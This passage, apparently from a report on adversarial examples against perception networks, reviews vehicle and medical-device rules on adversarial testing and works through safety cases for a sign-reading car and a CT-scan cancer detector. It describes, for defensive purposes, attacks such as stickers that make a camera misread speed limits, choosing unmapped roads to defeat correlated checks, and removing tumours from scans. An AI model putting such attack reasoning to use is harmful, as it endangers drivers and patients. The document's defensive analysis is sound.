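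Opponents of the cameras also use cruder methods. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) describes people damaging the cameras, and Schappert's *Fighting Flock* (2026) covers methods ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns. The sceptics are therefore right that an adversarial pattern is rarely the easiest option.

However, the case shows that someone can have a motive to make adversarial patterns without wanting to cause a crash. Swearingen started the project because he wanted to attend a protest without being tracked, and it also makes patterns for clothing. If a pattern designed to hide someone from surveillance also worked on a car's pedestrian detector, the wearer would be in danger even though no one had attacked the car. The camera tests do not show whether this would happen, and a car with LiDAR or radar might still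 detect the person. Car makers could find out by testing their detectors on such clothing.

### What the rules require

Most rules for cars and medical devices require or advise makers to analyse security risks, but leave them to choose the tests. Few mention adversarial examples:

| Rule or standard | Legal force | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, vehicle cybersecurity | Binding in countries that apply it, including EU members | Security tests required, but adversarial examples not named |
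| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), vehicle cybersecurity | Voluntary | Depends on the maker's risk analysis |
| ISO 21448 (2022), safety of driving functions | Voluntary | Absent, because deliberate attacks are outside its scope |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), AI in road vehicles | Voluntary | No fixed test, but robustness is a property to consider |
| UL 4600 (2020, later revised), autonomous products | Voluntary | No fixed test; the developer must justify its own evidence |
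| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Binding in countries that apply it | No separate test; relies on Regulation 155 for cyberattacks |
| US road safety agency's cybersecurity guidance (2022) | Voluntary | Suggested indirectly, as a risk to consider |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance for medical devices | Recommendations that support a binding law | Security tests expected, but no specific adversarial test |
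| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices (January 2025) | Not binding | Suggested indirectly, as a threat to address |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for AI in medical devices from August 2028 | Protective measures required where appropriate, but no fixed test |

Under Regulation 155, an authority checks that the manufacturer manages cybersecurity throughout the vehicle's life and has tested its protective measures. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, and gives the example of a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. A sticker on a road sign has a similar effect, but the attacker never touches the car, so a manufacturer could argue that this entry does not cover it.

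Makers often use ISO/SAE 21434 to organise this work. Under the standard, they rate how feasible each attack is, for example by the time, expertise and equipment it takes. A maker could cite the evidence that attackers prefer simpler methods, give adversarial stickers a low rating and test them very little. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but performs poorly, such as when a camera misreads a dirty sign. An adversarial sticker deliberately exploits the same kind of weakness, so the safety team and the security team could each assume that the other is dealing with it.

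In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal safety standards include no adversarial test. The road safety agency, NHTSA, advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras and inputs that cause machine-learning systems to make false detections. Since 2021, it has also required reports of certain crashes involving automated driving. A wider UN regulation on automated driving, which negotiators planned to adopt in June 2026, would rely on audits of the manufacturer's safety management and safety case.

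Since 2023, US law has required makers of connected medical devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. The FDA's guidance recommends a threat model and security testing. Its 2025 draft guidance on AI also lists inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats that makers should address. The agency planned to finalise the draft in the financial year that ended in September 2026, but even final guidance is not legally binding.

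Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use adversarial examples, which the article mentions by name. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, the technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context.

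Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to many AI medical devices but not directly to cars. Annex I lists product laws in two sections, with those for medical devices in Section A and those for cars in Section B. AI counts as high-risk if it is a Section A product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess that product. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, postponed the duties for these systems to 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to Section B products, and Article 15 is not among them, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Instead, the Act amends the EU's vehicle laws so that the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

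The EU AI Act's effect on medical devices could still shrink. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission can limit the Act's application where medical-device law already has similar requirements for AI.

It is also not yet clear what level of robustness would be "appropriate". A maker that follows the EU's official harmonised standards is presumed to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) also identifies shortcomings in the article and tries to connect its legal terms with those used in machine-learning research. Until the remaining standards are published, two makers could test against very different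 attacks and both argue that they had done enough.

### When several checks fail together

A maker can justify using a vulnerable network if other parts of the system catch its errors. Makers usually present this justification in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Such arguments often multiply small probabilities. If two checks each miss 1% of errors and fail independently, only 1 error in 10,000 gets past both.

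Reliability engineers allow for causes that disable several checks at once. In a simple version of their calculation, each check fails with probability p, and a share β of those failures has a common cause:

P(all n checks fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and β = 10%, the results are:

| Number of checks | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
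|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

The third check adds almost nothing, because the shared failures alone occur once in 1,000 cases. An attacker makes matters worse by looking for the shared weakness, and can choose the road, so a failure probability averaged over all roads does not apply to an attack.

A safety case should therefore estimate separately how often attacks occur and how often an attack causes harm. The sceptics' evidence concerns only how often attacks occur, which can rise quickly if someone publishes an easy method. The designer has much more control over whether an attack causes harm.

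### A safety case for a sign reader

A hypothetical car sets its cruising speed from road signs, and its maker wants to show that an altered or false sign will not make the car exceed the speed limit. A sticker makes the camera read 35 as 85 on half of all approaches. The car then checks the reading in two ways. It compares the reading with a digital map, but this misses the error 2% of the time because the map has no entry for the road. It also rejects speeds that are implausible for the type of road, but this check fails 10% of the time.

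If the failures are independent, the car accepts the false limit on

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001

of approaches, or one in 1,000. But if the second check gets the road type from the same map, a missing entry disables both checks. The rate is then at least 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, or one in 100. An attacker who chooses a road that is missing from the map succeeds on half of all approaches, as if the car had no checks at all.

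The designer can close this gap by letting the car speed up only when the map confirms the higher limit. On a new road, the car may then travel too slowly until the maker updates the map. An attacker would need a map entry that lists too high a limit to defeat this rule, and a sticker cannot create one. The car should also check the map before it stores a sign in memory, so that a single false reading cannot persist.

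A vehicle maker can treat LiDAR as an independent check against phantom signs shown on a screen, but not against a printed sign on which someone has lengthened a digit with tape.

A hidden stop sign needs a different argument. The map can show the car a permanent sign, but not one that road workers put up that morning. The car therefore has to watch for crossing traffic and slow down when it cannot tell who has priority, just as it must when the wind has blown a sign over.

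Monitoring can shorten an attack. Suppose 400 cars from one maker pass the altered sign each day and report every disagreement between camera and map. If the camera and map normally disagree on 0.5% of passes, the maker expects two reports a day from that place. A sticker that fools the camera half the time would produce about 200. The maker could then warn the other cars and ask the road authority to inspect the sign, though this would not protect the first cars to pass.

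The maker also needs evidence from attacks on the complete car at normal road speeds. Outside researchers had to design their stickers using public detectors, but the maker knows its network's weights and can run white-box and adaptive attacks. A certificate of robustness against patches could support the maker's safety argument for attacks using stickers up to the certified size.

### A safety case for a scan reader

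A hospital might use software to look for lung cancer in CT scans that a radiologist also reads. It would want to show that an altered file will not cause both to miss a cancer. If each misses 10% of cancers and their errors are independent, both will miss the same 1% of cancers.

That calculation fails when an attacker removes the tumour from the file. In the CT-GAN study, the screening network missed 87% of the cancers removed from the scans, and the radiologists missed 90%. These figures imply that the network and an average radiologist both missed between 77% and 87% of the cancers. The hospital therefore can't count the radiologist as an independent check against this attack, as it can against invisible noise.

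The safety case therefore needs a check that does not depend on how the image looks, such as a digital signature added inside the scanner. If the viewing software wrongly accepted 1% of altered files, and both readers missed the cancer in about 80% of those, the attack would succeed about 0.8% of the time. Such a signature would have exposed changes made by the device that Mirsky and colleagues hid in a hospital.

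A digital signature would not stop someone who controlled the scanner or had stolen its signing key. The hospital can check for added tumours by repeating the scan or taking a tissue sample before treatment. Removed tumours are harder to catch because a scan that looks healthy does not normally lead to another examination. Comparing the scan with an earlier one might reveal that a known nodule has disappeared, unless the attacker altered both.

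Random audits would rarely find such an attack. If one scan in 10,000 is altered and the hospital re-examines 2% of scans, it will select an altered one about once in every 500,000 scans. The hospital can instead check the signature on every file automatically. When a signature fails, it can withhold the model's result, retrieve the original from the scanner and scan the patient again if necessary. An attacker could corrupt many signatures to force the hospital to stop using the model, so the hospital also needs enough radiologists to keep working without it.

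If a new attack appears after approval, the maker may want to retrain the network on examples of it. Akkaoui, Zahidi and colleagues (2026), in *Developing medical devices with emerging technologies*, describe an FDA framework for managing such updates through a change plan agreed in advance. Retraining against a known attack is easier than preparing for every possible one, but the maker also has to repeat the tests on unaltered scans, because the retrained network may miss cancers that the old one found.
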